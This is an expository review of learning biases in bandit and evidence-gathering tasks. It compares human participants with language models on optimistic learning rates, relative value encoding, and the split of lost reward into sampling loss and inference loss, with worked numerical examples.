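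A more flexible model would not necessarily solve the problem. In *Better Behavioral Prediction, More Faithful Model Ablations*, Xie (2026) simulated players with known choice rules in a four-armed bandit game with drifting payoffs. In one condition, their choices depended only on payoffs, apart from occasional random choices. A language model fine-tuned on these choices gave the typical choice a probability of 68 percent, almost as high as the 70 percent from the true rule. Xie then replaced each player's past payoffs with another player's. The true rule's figure fell to 9 percent, but the language model's fell only to 56 percent, because a player's earlier choices also reveal a lot about which machine had been paying well. Using the language model as a stand-in for the players would therefore have led to the false conclusion that payoffs mattered little to them.

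## Learning from good and bad outcomes

In the choice models of the previous section, good and bad surprises of equal size change a player's estimate by the same amount. Psychologists have tested this assumption in simple learning tasks with two options, and it does not hold for many people. On average, people learn more from payoffs that beat their expectations than from payoffs that fall short. They also tend to learn whether an arm was the better or worse of its pair, which misleads them when the arm is later paired with a different one. Language models have shown both patterns, so researchers who compare them with people have to decide whether a machine should share a human bias.

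### One payoff sequence, two sets of learning rates

The usual model of the first bias keeps the standard learning rule but uses two learning rates. The player multiplies the prediction error by a good-news rate when the payoff is better than expected and by a bad-news rate when it is worse.

Suppose an arm pays 1 point or nothing, the player starts with an estimate of 0.50, and the first five payoffs are 1, 0, 0, 1 and 0.

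| Payoff | Estimate with both rates at 0.3 | Estimate with rates of 0.4 (good news) and 0.1 (bad news) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| 0 | 0.46 | 0.63 |
| 0 | 0.32 | 0.57 |
| 1 | 0.52 | 0.74 |
| 0 | 0.37 | 0.67 |

The arm has paid twice in five pulls. The first player's estimate ends near that average, while the second player thinks the arm pays two times in three. More pulls will not correct the error. An estimate stops drifting when the average rise from wins equals the average fall from losses, which for an arm that pays with probability p happens at

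p × good-news rate / (p × good-news rate + (1 − p) × bad-news rate).

For an arm that pays 40 percent of the time, this gives 0.40 with equal rates and 0.73 with the unequal ones.

### Good news about one's own choice

Lefebvre, Lebreton and colleagues (2017), in *Behavioural and neural characterization of optimistic reinforcement learning*, measured learning rates for good and bad outcomes in 85 people. Participants saw abstract symbols in four fixed pairs, each pair 24 times, and learned by trial and error which symbol to pick. Each symbol won €0.50 either 25 or 75 percent of the time. A losing choice paid nothing in the first group of 50 people and cost €0.50 in the second group of 35.

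The average learning rate from good news was 0.36 in the first group and 0.45 in the second, while the average rate from bad news was 0.22 and 0.18. The gap was at least as large when people lost real money, so it was not caused by a payoff of zero being too mild to count as bad news.

These averages combine two kinds of people. In the first group, a single learning rate described 25 of the 50 people better, after the two-rate model was penalised for its extra parameter. The other 25 had average rates of 0.27 for good outcomes and 0.04 for bad ones, so they almost ignored bad outcomes. Somebody with those rates who kept choosing a symbol that wins 25 percent of the time would come to value it as if it won 69 percent of the time. These people also formed stronger preferences without cause. When both symbols in a pair won 25 percent of the time, they chose their favourite on 73 percent of trials,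 compared with 62 percent for the others. When one symbol really was better, the two halves chose it about equally often (78 and 74 percent, a difference that could be chance).

A win on the chosen symbol is pleasant, but it also confirms the choice. To tell which matters, researchers show players what the other symbol would have paid. In *Confirmation bias in human reinforcement learning* (2017), Stefano Palminteri and colleagues found that people learned more from the chosen option when it did better than expected, but more from the unchosen option when it did worse. The simplest model that fitted had one learning rate for outcomes that confirmed the player's choice and a lower one for outcomes that contradicted it. In their 2022 review, *The computational roots of positivity and confirmation biases in reinforcement learning*, Palminteri and Maël Lebreton describe the same general pattern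 across tasks and species.

### Habit as a rival explanation

A player who loses on an arm and picks it again may have discounted the loss, or may tend to repeat choices regardless of outcome. A model without a term for this tendency, called perseveration, can fit the repeated choice only by lowering the learning rate for bad outcomes. Perseveration also distorted the estimates of directed exploration in the drifting game.

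The obvious remedy is to add a habit term that grows each time the player picks an arm and fades when the player picks the other. *Choice-confirmation bias and gradual perseveration in human reinforcement learning* (2023) added such a term to its analysis of a set of earlier experiments. The asymmetry shrank but stayed different from zero in most of them.

Vidal-Perez, Dolan and Moran (2025) showed in *Learning asymmetry or perseveration?* that the remedy is incomplete. They fitted each participant in ten published experiments with a model that had a habit but equal learning rates. They then simulated 1,001 sets of choices per participant from that model and fitted them with the full model. The full model found an asymmetry in nearly every experiment, although the simulated choices were made without one. This was partly because a common fitting method assumes in advance that habits are weak,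 which leaves the learning rates to account for the remaining repetition. Without that assumption the false asymmetry was smaller, but it took about 7,000 trials per person to disappear, compared with the 200 to 400 in typical experiments.

Vidal-Perez and colleagues therefore tested whether the asymmetry in each experiment was larger than habit alone would produce. Measured as the difference between the two learning rates, the asymmetry exceeded that level in five of the ten experiments, including both from 2017 with the €0.50 symbols. Measured as a share of the overall learning rate, it did so in four. The pooled asymmetry across all ten experiments, a difference of about 0.1, also exceeded what habit alone would produce.

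Besides habit, changing learning rates and initial expectations could also explain why people seem to learn more from good outcomes than from bad ones. *Learning From Success or Failure?* found this asymmetry in 225 people when it modelled their learning rates as fixed, but not when the rates could change over time. One possible reason is that a player settles on a good arm and then stops learning from any outcome. Wins on that arm are no longer surprising, so ignoring them has no visible effect, but ignoring the occasional loss does. A model with fixed rates would record this as a low learning rate for bad outcomes. *The shadowing effect of initial expectation on learning asymmetry* points to what players expect before the first payoff. If a model assumes they expect 0 when they really expect 0.5, it treats an early payoff of 0 as unsurprising, although the player was disappointed.

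In *Hybrid neural–cognitive models reveal how memory shapes human reward learning*, Eckstein, Summerfield and colleagues (2026) question a more basic assumption, that a few running estimates both summarise past payoffs and drive the next choice. If that assumption is wrong, separate learning rates for good and bad outcomes describe behaviour but do not measure a mental process. The human evidence supports a modest average difference between the two rates, though many people show no difference and earlier fits exaggerated it.

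### When the asymmetry raises earnings

Palminteri and colleagues called the bias maladaptive in their tasks because participants with more of it learned worse, particularly after the experimenters swapped the payoffs of the two symbols. Lefebvre, Summerfield and Bogacz (2022), in *A Normative Account of Confirmation Bias During Reinforcement Learning*, judged it more favourably, based on simulations of players who see both payoffs after every choice.

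Their explanation depends on players choosing noisily. Suppose two arms pay 65 and 35 percent of the time, and the player chooses by softmax with an inverse temperature of 3.3, which is fairly noisy. With equal learning rates, the estimates settle around the true values of 0.65 and 0.35, but the gap of 0.30 leads the player to the better arm on only 73 percent of pulls. With a learning rate of 0.35 for confirming outcomes and 0.15 for the rest, the estimates are near 0.77 and 0.23 under the equations of Lefebvre, Summerfield and Bogacz. These estimates are less accurate but further apart, so the player picks the better arm about 86 percent of the time. The average reward rises from roughly 0.57 to 0.61 points per pull.

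In games of 1,024 pulls, averaged over many pairs of arms, the best biased players earned 1.6, 4.6 and 5.5 percent more than players who kept a plain average of payoffs. The advantage rose with the amount of noise. Among players who always took the arm with the higher estimate, those who kept a plain average earned about 0.2 percent more than the biased ones.

Too much confirmation bias hurts performance because a false belief can sustain itself. Suppose a player without choice noise faces two arms that pay with probabilities p and 1 − p, where p is the higher. If the learning rate for confirming outcomes is more than p / (1 − p) times the rate for disconfirming ones, a player who starts out favouring the worse arm can keep choosing it until a chance run of outcomes corrects the belief. With a smaller ratio, the player drifts back to the better arm. The threshold is 3 for arms of 75 and 25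 percent, and 1.5 for arms of 60 and 40 percent. This helps to reconcile the two findings. When Lefebvre, Summerfield and Bogacz simulated the 2017 experiment with each participant's own level of noise, most people's learning rates were close to the best available, so the bias would harm those in whom it was strongest.

Hoxha, Sperber and Palminteri (2024), in *Evolving choice hysteresis in reinforcement learning*, studied the harder case in which players see only the payoff of the arm they chose. They simulated evolution in a population of 1,000 players, each with its own learning rates, inverse temperature and habit strength. In each of 200 generations, every player made 160 pulls, then the worst 50 were removed and the best 50 were duplicated. When the odds stayed fixed, players evolved a higher learning rate for good news than for bad in all 100 repetitions for six of the seven settings.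 In the seventh, where the arms paid 45 and 95 percent of the time, a higher bad-news rate evolved in 64 of the 100 repetitions. Most pulls win in that setting, so a loss is rarer and more informative. When the arms swapped odds 31 times within the 160 pulls, a higher bad-news rate evolved every time, since a loss is then often the first sign of a swap. A habit of repeating choices never evolved in any game with swaps.

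### Carrying a rank into a new pair

The second bias appears when experimenters separate arms that people learned about together. *Reference-point centering and range-adaptation enhance human reinforcement learning* used fixed pairs of symbols with stakes of either €1 or 10 cents, then a transfer test with the symbols in new combinations.

*Intrinsic rewards explain context-sensitive valuation in reinforcement learning* reports results for 60 people in a task of this kind. One symbol had a 75 percent chance of paying 0.1, an average of 0.075 per choice, and was the better of its pair. Another had a 25 percent chance of paying 1, an average of 0.25, but was the worse of its pair. In the transfer test, people chose the first symbol 71 percent of the time and the second 41 percent, whereas a player who had learned the real values would choose the second more often. These rates are averages over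 all the pairings in the test, not a direct comparison of the two symbols.

The effect also appears between options with identical reward histories. In *Learning relative values in the striatum induces violations of normative decision making*, people preferred the one that had previously been paired with a poor option.

Learning by rank makes small differences easier to notice, because a few cents stand out more on a scale fitted to one pair of options than on a scale that also has to fit payoffs of a euro. *Outcome context-dependence is not WEIRD* (WEIRD stands for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic) tested 561 people in several countries. They picked the better option 80 percent of the time both when the two options differed by 5 points on average and when they differed by half a point.

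Habit may also explain part of this bias. People choose the better symbol of a pair more often while learning, and *Action repetition biases choice in context-dependent decision-making*, which reanalysed 15 datasets, found that they later overvalue whatever they chose more often. When people choose freely, it is hard to separate the effect of a symbol's rank from the effect of how often they chose it.

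### Unequal learning rates in language models

*In-context learning agents are asymmetric belief updaters* (Schubert, Jagadish and colleagues, 2024) tested Claude v1.3, an early Anthropic model, on three of the human tasks. The prompt described the symbols as slot machines and listed all earlier payoffs, and the model was set to always give its most probable answer.

In the four-pair task from 2017, Claude's regret fell from 9 cents on the first visit to a casino to 5 cents on the last, much as people's does. Over 50 runs, its fitted learning rate was 0.87 for good news and 0.10 for bad news, a far wider gap than in people. When the prompt also listed what the other machine would have paid, Claude learned more from bad news than from good news about the unchosen machine, as people do. In the third task, half of the listed payoffs came from visits by "someone else". Claude's learning rates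 for its own visits were 0.35 for good news and 0.08 for bad news, but a single rate was enough to fit its learning from the other player's visits. People in the matching 2020 experiment by Valérian Chambon and colleagues also learned equally from good and bad news when they had not made the choice themselves.

Schubert and colleagues then trained small networks from scratch to earn as much as possible in thousands of randomly generated bandit games. These networks showed the same three patterns and earned more than both Claude and the human participants. Schubert and colleagues take this as a sign that asymmetric learning can be rational in such tasks.

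This conclusion calls for caution because their choice models had no term for habit. A habit of repeating one's own choices could produce all three results, since someone else's choices would not strengthen it. Language models are prone to such repetition, as their rigid play in the win-or-lose games showed. Schubert and colleagues acknowledge that some other process might explain the fitted rates.

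The trained networks may only appear to learn asymmetrically. Training of this kind is known to bring a network's play close to that of an ideal Bayesian learner, which gives wins and losses equal weight when it updates its beliefs. Such a learner's learning rate falls as evidence accumulates. A model with two fixed rates, one for wins and one for losses, cannot express this decline and may mistake it for an asymmetry. The networks therefore show that a player can look asymmetric and still earn more than people, but the asymmetry may not be the cause of the higher earnings.

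### Relative values in language models

*Relative Value Encoding in Large Language Models* (Hayes, Yax and Palminteri, 2025) tested the second bias on GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mixtral. It used five tasks adapted from human studies, with 30 runs for every combination of task, model and prompt. During 48 to 60 learning trials, the models saw the payoffs of all the machines on offer, and these payoffs stayed in the prompt. A transfer test then offered every possible pair of machines, without feedback. One version of the prompt listed the payoffs neutrally, and the other added sentences comparing the payoffs within each round.

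The comparisons raised accuracy in the learning phase from 74.6 to 81.5 percent and lowered it in the transfer test from 77.1 to 73.4 percent. The table gives the share of transfer choices that went to the machine that ranked higher in its original group, averaged over the four models. The second column gives the share for a player who always chose the machine with the higher average payoff, so a figure above it indicates bias.

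| Task | Payoff-maximising player | Neutral list | With comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four pairs, gains and losses in euros | 62.5% | 64.3% | 77.6% |
| Two pairs, 0 or 1 point | 75.0% | 73.8% | 78.7% |
| Four pairs, graded payoffs in dollars | 62.5% | 72.1% | 92.6% |
| Two pairs and two groups of three, graded payoffs | 96.9% | 81.1% | 93.6% |
| Four pairs, two possible payoffs per machine | 50.0% | 57.7% | 72.1% |

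The bias was statistically reliable in two tasks with the neutral list and in four with the comparisons. The remaining task, which used groups of three, was unlikely to reveal the bias because rank never favoured the worse machine in its choices.

In the graded-dollar task with comparisons, GPT-3.5, Llama 2 and Mixtral strongly preferred a machine that paid $18 on average to one that paid $33, because the $18 machine had been the better of its pair and the $33 machine the worse of its pair. Averaging the payoffs in the prompt would have given the right answer, so the models did not have to remember anything.

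Hayes and colleagues describe such choices with a mixture of two scales:

value = (1 − ω) × payoff on the scale of the whole task + ω × payoff on the scale of the current round.

On the second scale, the best payoff of a round counts as 1 and the worst as 0. Payoffs in the graded-dollar task ran from about $12 to $39, so on the first scale $18 is about 0.22, $21 is 0.33 and $33 is 0.78. A machine that usually wins its pair with $18 overtakes one that usually loses its pair with $21 once ω exceeds 0.10, and overtakes the $33 machine at about 0.36. The average fitted ω was 0.11 with the neutral list and 0.26 with the comparisons, so a typical model would wrongly prefer the $18 machine to the $21 machine but not to the $33 machine. The three models that preferred $18 to $33 must have weighted the second scale more heavily in that task, or unequal learning rates contributed. The fitted learning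 rates were unequal, at about 0.5 for confirming payoffs and 0.2 for the others, although this choice model also lacked a habit term.

The effect does not require training on human conversation and feedback. Gemma-7B, which was trained only to predict text, chose the higher-ranked machine 61 percent of the time with the neutral list and 91 percent with the comparisons, where 62.5 percent would have been ideal. Hayes and colleagues also found that the difference in rank between the two machines on offer predicted the activity of 3 percent of the 3,072 units in the model's last layer with the neutral list and 72 percent with the comparisons. The difference in actual payoff predicted the activity of 19 percent of the units with the neutral list and 2 percent with the comparisons.

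Hayes and colleagues ran their main experiments in March and April 2024 and told the models not to explain their choices. In an earlier study, telling models to estimate each machine's expected payoff before choosing had nearly removed the bias. The main experiments are therefore weak evidence about current models, which can work out the average payoffs in thinking mode before they answer.

### Scoring a machine against a human bias

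A model that learns equally from good and bad outcomes and ignores rank fails as a stand-in for human participants, however much it earns. Claude v1.3 would also fail. Its bias is in the same direction as people's, but the gap between its two learning rates was 0.77, compared with 0.14 in the first human group from 2017. Its 50 runs also had nearly identical learning rates for good news, while a single learning rate better described half of that human group. A convincing set of simulated participants would need to include some without the bias.

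The human figure is the wrong target for a machine meant to earn reward, and the right target changes with the task. On a scale like CogBench's, which puts equal learning rates at 0 and the average person at 1, a machine scoring 0 would look deficient, although it would be closer than the average person to what evolved in the simulations with frequent swaps. Relative valuation likewise does no harm while the original pairs stay together, but it starts to reduce reward when a known option is paired with a new one. Overall accuracy can hide this problem. GPT-4 had the best transfer score of the four models, 84.7 percent, but in a smaller version of the graded-dollar task it chose the $21 machine over the $18 one in only 1 of 57 runs.

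The defence of this bias in people may not extend to machines. ENS, the Paris university where Palminteri works, summarised the 2022 review in *Some cognitive biases would contaminate even our simplest mental mechanisms*, which suggests that adding such biases to artificial intelligence algorithms could improve them. In the simulations that showed both payoffs, however, the bias helped only because it protected players from their own noisy choices. The models that Hayes and colleagues tested also saw both payoffs, but they chose with little noise. Their average inverse temperature in the learning phase was about 18, with payoffs scaled from 0 to 1, so a gap of 0.30 between unbiased estimates of the two arms would lead them to choose the better arm more than 99 percent of the time.

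## Gathering evidence before a single decision

In the games described so far, every pull provided both a payoff and information. A poor score could mean that a player pulled the wrong arms, or that they pulled informative arms but drew the wrong conclusion. In *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*, Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026) separated information from payoff with a task in which collecting evidence earns nothing and the whole reward depends on one answer at the end.

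### One biased button among four

The player sees four buttons, A to D, and each press shows red or green. One button, chosen at random for each game, shows red 90 percent of the time, and the other three show red 50 percent of the time. After 2 to 15 presses, the player guesses which button is biased, winning 100 points if right and losing 100 if wrong. Before each press, the program blocks up to three buttons. A player who presses C five times in a row may be following the evidence or repeating a habit, and their choices when C is blocked help show which.

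Bayes's rule gives the probability that each button is the biased one, based on the colours seen so far. Every button starts with a weight of 1. Each red multiplies the pressed button's weight by 0.9/0.5 = 1.8, and each green multiplies it by 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. A button's probability is its weight divided by the sum of all four weights.

| Press and colour | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first press | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
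| C shows red | 21% | 21% | 38% | 21% |
| C shows red | 16% | 16% | 52% | 16% |
| A shows green | 4% | 18% | 60% | 18% |
| C shows green | 7% | 35% | 23% | 35% |

One green cancels the evidence from almost three reds, because the biased button rarely shows green. In the last row, B and D are tied as the most likely to be the biased button, although the player has never pressed either.

### Why the favourite is the right button to press

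Suppose C has just shown red and the player has one press left before naming the most probable button. If the player presses C again, the answer will be right 44.2 percent of the time. Pressing A leaves the chance at 37.5 percent, the same as answering immediately, because a red on A would only tie it with C and a green would leave C ahead. If C had shown green, pressing it again would leave the chance at 31.3 percent, while pressing any other button would raise it to 43.8 percent.

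Guiomar and colleagues solved the game by dynamic programming, which for 15 presses means evaluating 490,314 possible records. The optimal player names the right button 41.7 percent of the time after 2 presses and 83.4 percent after 15, averaging 67.8 percent over all game lengths. The simple rule of always pressing the most probable available button, then naming the most probable button at the end, is equally successful at every length.

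The rule contains no bonus for little-known buttons, which sets this task apart from the earlier ones. The rule is also specific to these settings. Guiomar and colleagues repeated the calculation with three or four buttons, biases from 60 to 99 percent and different amounts of blocking. With a weaker bias or less blocking, the rule sometimes fell short of the optimum, though never by more than 0.23 percentage points.

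### Sampling loss and inference loss

Any player's shortfall from the optimum can now be split in two:

1. Start from the optimal player's success rate, rounded to 68 percent.
2. Take the presses the player actually made and the colours that came up, and let a program name the most probable button in each game. Its success rate measures how good the player's evidence was. The drop from step 1 is the sampling loss.
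3. Take the player's own success rate. The drop from step 2 is the inference loss.

One 15-press game illustrates the second kind. C showed five reds and two greens, A showed three reds and one green, and B and D each showed one of each. The weights are 0.76 for C, 1.17 for A and 0.36 for each of the others, so A is the most likely answer at 44 percent, with C at 29 percent. The program would name A, which was correct. Guiomar and colleagues gave this record to gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, at two levels of reasoning effort. At low effort it answered C, saying that C had come up red twice. This error counts as inference loss because the evidence favoured the correct button.

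At high effort, the model listed all 15 presses, worked out the share of reds for each button and answered A. This was the right answer, but the model did not use Bayes's rule. Comparing shares ranks a button with one red in one press above a button with five reds in six, although the evidence for the second button is about twice as strong (a weight of 3.8, compared with 1.8 for the first).

### People and models fall short in different places

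The human data come from a one-hour, in-person competition with 50 participants. The 46 who finished played 100 games each and named the right button about 61 percent of the time. Their sampling loss was 1.5 points and their inference loss was 5.8, so they pressed almost as well as the optimal player, and most of the reward they lost came from their final answers.

The language models, all released in 2025 or earlier, showed the reverse. Guiomar and colleagues tested eight of them at low effort and at high effort, which they call extended reasoning. The table lists five of the eight, and its success rates are calculated as 68 minus the two losses.

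| Player | Sampling loss, low → high effort | Inference loss, low → high effort | Success rate, low → high effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1.5 | 5.8 | 60.8% |
| GPT-5 mini | 7.9 → 4.1 | 11.4 → 1.2 | 48.7% → 62.7% |
| GPT-5 | 7.3 → 6.4 | 15.6 → 1.9 | 45.1% → 59.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7.4 → 4.6 | 22.8 → 2.2 | 37.8% → 61.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 7.6 → 4.8 | 8.8 → 2.5 | 51.6% → 60.7% |
| Grok 3 mini | 6.2 → 4.5 | 1.7 → 2.0 | 60.1% → 61.5% |

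Across the eight models, extended reasoning cut the average inference loss by 10.9 points, to 2.9, and the average sampling loss by only 3.0, to 5.1. This suggests that reasoning may help a model use evidence more than it helps the model collect it, which could be one reason thinking mode did not reliably lower regret in the ten-round reward games of Zhang and colleagues.

The two reductions are on different scales, however. Fifteen careless presses still provide a good deal of information, whereas a careless final answer can lose some 40 points. GPT-5 at low effort pressed buttons almost regardless of the evidence, yet its sampling loss was only 7.3 points. Extended reasoning removed more than a third of the sampling loss and nearly four-fifths of the inference loss, so inference still improved more, but the gap is smaller than the reductions of 3.0 and 10.9 points suggest.

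At high effort, gpt-oss-20b wrote roughly 8,000 to 12,000 tokens (word fragments) of reasoning before each press and 2,000 to 5,000 before the final answer, yet its presses improved less than its final answers. The amount of reasoning alone therefore does not explain the difference in improvement.

All 36 combinations of model and setting had a higher sampling loss than people did. The difference was statistically clear in every case except Gemini 2.5 Pro at high effort, whose loss was 2.8 points. The human figure, based on 4,600 games, has a margin of error of about 1.4 points either way, which is too small to explain the gap between people and most models.

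Part of the gap may come from the interface. People played a graphical version in which they could not press a blocked button, while the models typed a letter and wasted the round if they named a blocked button. Leaving out games with such errors hardly changed the effect of extended reasoning (10.4 points on inference, 3.9 on sampling), but this doesn't show how much of the remaining gap between models and people comes from these errors.

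The human players were in a contest, so they probably tried harder than people who click through an online experiment for a flat fee, and the average leaves out four who didn't finish. But playing 100 games in an hour left them less than four seconds per choice, which may account for some of the 5.8 points lost at the final answer. Individual success rates ran from 37 to 77 percent. Nobody can expect to beat 67.8 percent, so the top scores include luck. With 100 games per person, chance alone moves a score by about 5 points.

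### Memory, strategy and bias

To describe how players differ, Guiomar and colleagues fitted a choice model that begins with the Bayesian beliefs and lets a player depart from them in several ways.

The memory parameter, β (unrelated to the inverse temperature of earlier sections), sets how much old evidence counts. At zero, all presses count equally. A positive value gives more weight to recent presses, and a negative value gives more weight to early ones. The human value of 0.08 means that a colour seen ten presses ago has 45 percent of the weight of the latest one. For gpt-oss-20b at low effort the value was −2.3, which gives the second press a tenth of the weight of the first and later presses almost none. That matches its answer in the 15-press game, where the first two presses were both C and both red.

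Two strategy parameters set how strictly choices follow those beliefs. With perfect memory and a value of 1 for the final answer, a player names each button as often as it is likely to be right, which is called probability matching. In the same game, this player would name A 44 percent of the time. The human value of 1.7 raises this to 57 percent, and the value fitted to the optimal player, 10.5, raises it to 99 percent. The models at high effort had values between 1.6 and 2.1, close to the human value.

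People and models differ much more in the sampling parameter, which was 1.7 for people, 3.8 for the optimal player and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the eight models at high effort. If one button stands at 50 percent on the last press and the other three at 17 percent each, the human value gives a 69 percent chance of pressing the favourite, ignoring habits and blocking, while a value of 0.6 gives 39 percent. The models' presses depend only loosely on the answer they would give if the game stopped there.

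The remaining parameters measure a fixed preference for certain letters, perseveration, and failure to avoid blocked buttons. GPT-5 mini at low effort favoured A over D by about 26 to 1 when the evidence was neutral. High effort reduced this to about 3 to 1. People had almost no such preference.

Guiomar and colleagues checked the choice model by simulating games from each fit. The simulated players reproduced the real inference losses closely (a correlation of 0.95 across 38 players) and the sampling losses less well (0.75). One reason may be that the formula makes choices follow beliefs more strictly as a game goes on, at a steady rate, which rules out sudden changes of plan. The formula is therefore weakest on sampling, where people and models differ most. The human parameters also describe all 46 people as a single player, which can make a group of individually consistent people look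 noisy.

### A look inside one model

Because the weights of gpt-oss-20b are public, Guiomar and colleagues could compare the fitted parameters, which describe behaviour, with the model's internal activity. They recorded that activity during 50 games at each effort level and trained a probe, a simple linear predictor, to predict which button the model was about to choose. Probes worked well at the effort level they were trained on but failed almost completely at the other.

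They then followed a single game in which the evidence shifted from favoring C to favoring A around the eleventh press. At high effort, the activity resembled the average pattern for choosing C until round 12, then briefly resembled the pattern for B, and resembled the pattern for A from round 14 on. At low effort, it stayed close to the pattern for C throughout, as the fitted memory parameter predicted.

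This is modest evidence for the choice model. The researchers call it correlational, and the trajectory comes from one game. The recordings are also averages over the last five tokens of the written reasoning, where a model usually states its choice. For the 15-press game, one reasoning text ends with "Return C." and the other ends with a sentence giving A as the answer. The trajectory was measured in an early layer, where a probe may be detecting the letter the model has just written instead of a belief about the buttons.

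### Splitting regret by optimal exploitation

A year earlier, Grams, Betz and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Exploration of Large Language Models by Optimal Exploitation*, had divided a player's shortfall in a similar way for games that do pay along the way. Their models walked through grids of rooms or mazes containing balls worth 1 to 10 points and could collect up to three balls per episode. After each episode a program worked out the best route through everything the model had seen so far. Regret then splits into two parts:

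- exploration gap = best possible return − return of the program's route
- exploitation gap = return of the program's route − the model's own return

In one of the paper's small examples, regret doubles from 6 to 12 points between two episodes while the exploration gap halves from 6 to 3. The player has given up 9 points to explore and now knows more. Judged by total regret alone, the player would seem to have done worse.

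The split also distinguished models that earned about the same. In the final episode of the room game, with returns scaled so that the maximum is 1, GPT-4o had a regret of 0.44 and o1-mini, an early reasoning model, had 0.43. The exploration gap contributed 0.30 to GPT-4o's regret and 0.06 to o1-mini's. Only three of the eleven models had a clearly smaller exploration gap than a player moving at random. No humans played the game.

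The exploitation gap is harder to interpret than inference loss because it includes reward that a player gives up on purpose, so a good explorer can have a large gap. Presses in the button task earn nothing, so any inference loss is an error. The exploration gap compares the player with somebody who knows everything, which makes sense in a maze where one look reveals a ball's value permanently. In the button game, the same comparison would give even the optimal player a gap of 32 points, since somebody who already knew the biased button would always be right. Sampling loss is fairer when evidence is uncertain, because it compares players with the best that anyone could do in the same number of noisy presses.

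Karim and Keon (2026), in *Explore or Confirm?*, applied a comparable split to newer models in a simulated laboratory that allowed 60 noisy measurements. Exploration loss is the gap between the best candidate a model measured and the best that existed, and selection loss is the gap between that measured candidate and the one the model finally chose. On an artificial set of candidates, Opus 4.7 and two older models used 75 to 94 percent of their measurements on repeats. They found poorer candidates than a simple scripted rule did, but chose almost perfectly among those they had measured. GPT-6.1 Sol showed a milder form of this pattern. Gemini 3.1 Pro, by contrast, searched about as well as the script but then often picked a candidate it had measured only once, even after writing more than 16,000 tokens of reasoning before a single round. Most of these models therefore showed the same weakness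 in collecting evidence, but this study also had no human participants for comparison.

### Good sampling or a liking for red

People's small sampling loss can be explained without assuming that they seek information. If a button has probability p of being the biased one, pressing it shows red with probability 0.5 + 0.4 × p. The button most likely to be biased is therefore also the most likely to show red, and pressing it is optimal. A player who treated red as a reward and always pressed the button most likely to show it would make the same choices.

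There is some evidence that people feel such a pull. In *Competing cognitive pressures on human exploration* (Alméras, Chambon and Wyart, 2026), 31 people drew coloured shapes from two bags, each mostly blue or mostly orange. In one condition they had to find a bag of a given colour and earned money only for their final answer. They knew that the draws did not count, yet the typical participant still took 62.5 percent of the last draws from the bag of the target colour. The typical score on the final question was 93.8 percent, so people did separate searching from answering, but the target's colour influenced where they searched.

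When participants learned only at the end which colour they would have to identify, they could not seek out that colour as they drew. The best policy was to draw each time from the bag they were less certain about. People tended to do this later in a sequence, but at the start most drew several times in a row from one bag and then several times from the other, unlike an optimal player.

In *Interpretable abstractions of artificial neural networks predict behavior and neural activity* (D'Ambrogio, Grohn and colleagues, 2026), 20 people had to pick which of two patches of 100 dots had more red dots. The dots' colours appeared gradually as people looked, and time spent looking left less time for later rounds. People looked longer when the patches were hard to tell apart, roughly as an optimal player would. Where they looked depended on the ratio between the numbers of dots they had seen in the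 two patches, and they tended to even out what they knew about each, which would be a mistake in the button game.

Neither of these experiments included language models. Changing the numbers in the button game would not settle the matter, because a greedy player loses at most 0.23 points, which is far too small a difference to detect with 46 people. Settling it would take a question like the late-revealed colour, where liking one outcome does not help. The button game also fixes the number of presses, so it leaves out the decision to stop. Some of D'Ambrogio's participants kept looking for longer than was optimal, and they were right more often but completed fewer rounds and tended to earn less.

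## Larger search tasks: do bandit results carry over?

Nearly all the games so far have only a handful of arms, so a player can try every one within a few pulls. Outside the laboratory, somebody choosing a restaurant or a research topic has more options than they could ever try. They have to decide which options to explore as well as when to explore, and they judge an untried option mainly by its resemblance to ones they know. Small bandit tasks usually don't test this skill, because one arm's payoffs reveal little or nothing about another's. If people are unusually good at it, a machine could match them on a two-armed bandit and still fall far behind on a larger problem.

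### Guessing the value of untried options

*How Humans and Machines Navigate Complex Situations*, a press release from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, describes three experiments from 2018 in which 241 people searched for points on boards with more tiles than they had clicks. The second experiment used an 11-by-11 grid, which gave the game 121 arms, and players had 20 or 40 clicks. One random tile was visible from the start. Clicking a tile showed its payoff, which varied only slightly from click to click, and neighbouring tiles had similar payoffs. The first experiment used a row of 30 tiles with 5 or 10 clicks. The third used grids of real crop yields, since neighbouring plots in a field tend to have similar harvests.

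The researchers described players with a Gaussian process, a statistical method that estimates a whole surface from a few measured points. It starts from a rule for how alike two tiles should be:

similarity = exp(−distance² / (2 × λ²)).

The length scale λ sets how far a player generalises. At λ = 1, adjacent tiles have a similarity of 0.61, and tiles more than three steps apart have practically none. At λ = 2, tiles two steps apart have a similarity of 0.61. After a single click, and ignoring the small random variation in payoffs, the estimates for any other tile are

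- estimate = starting estimate + similarity × (payoff − starting estimate)
- uncertainty = starting uncertainty × √(1 − similarity²)

With more clicks, the method combines them all, giving less weight to clicks that lie close together because they provide much the same information. As in models of small bandits, each tile's score is its estimate plus a bonus weight times its uncertainty, and a softmax turns the scores into choice probabilities.

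Suppose a player expects an unknown tile to pay 50 points, with an uncertainty of 10, and the visible tile has paid 60. The table uses a bonus weight of 0.5, close to the researchers' estimate for people.

| Tile | Estimate at λ = 2 | Score at λ = 2 | Estimate at λ = 0.78 | Score at λ = 0.78 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The visible tile | 60.0 | 60.0 | 60.0 | 60.0 |
| One step away | 58.8 | 61.2 | 54.4 | 58.9 |
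| Two steps away | 56.1 | 60.0 | 50.4 | 55.4 |
| Far away | 50.0 | 55.0 | 50.0 | 55.0 |

The player with λ = 2 should click a neighbour, and the player with λ = 0.78 should click the visible tile again. A player who treats the tiles as unrelated gives every untried tile a score of 55 and has no reason to prefer one over another.

In the second experiment, the true value of λ was 2 on the smoother boards, and the typical estimate for people was 0.78. On the rougher boards, the true value was 1 and the typical estimate was 0.75. People therefore generalised less than the boards warranted. In simulated searches, too little generalisation usually did less harm than too much, and a slight underestimate of λ sometimes did better than the true value. Some caution is therefore sensible, but 0.78 is more than a slight underestimate of 2.

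The evidence that people generalise is more mixed for the grids than for the row of 30 tiles. On the row, Gaussian process models predicted 66 of the 81 people better than any rival, including a model that learned about each tile separately. On the grids, people mostly clicked near their last click. Once both models included this preference, the Gaussian process had only a marginal advantage on the generated boards and a negligible one on the crop boards.

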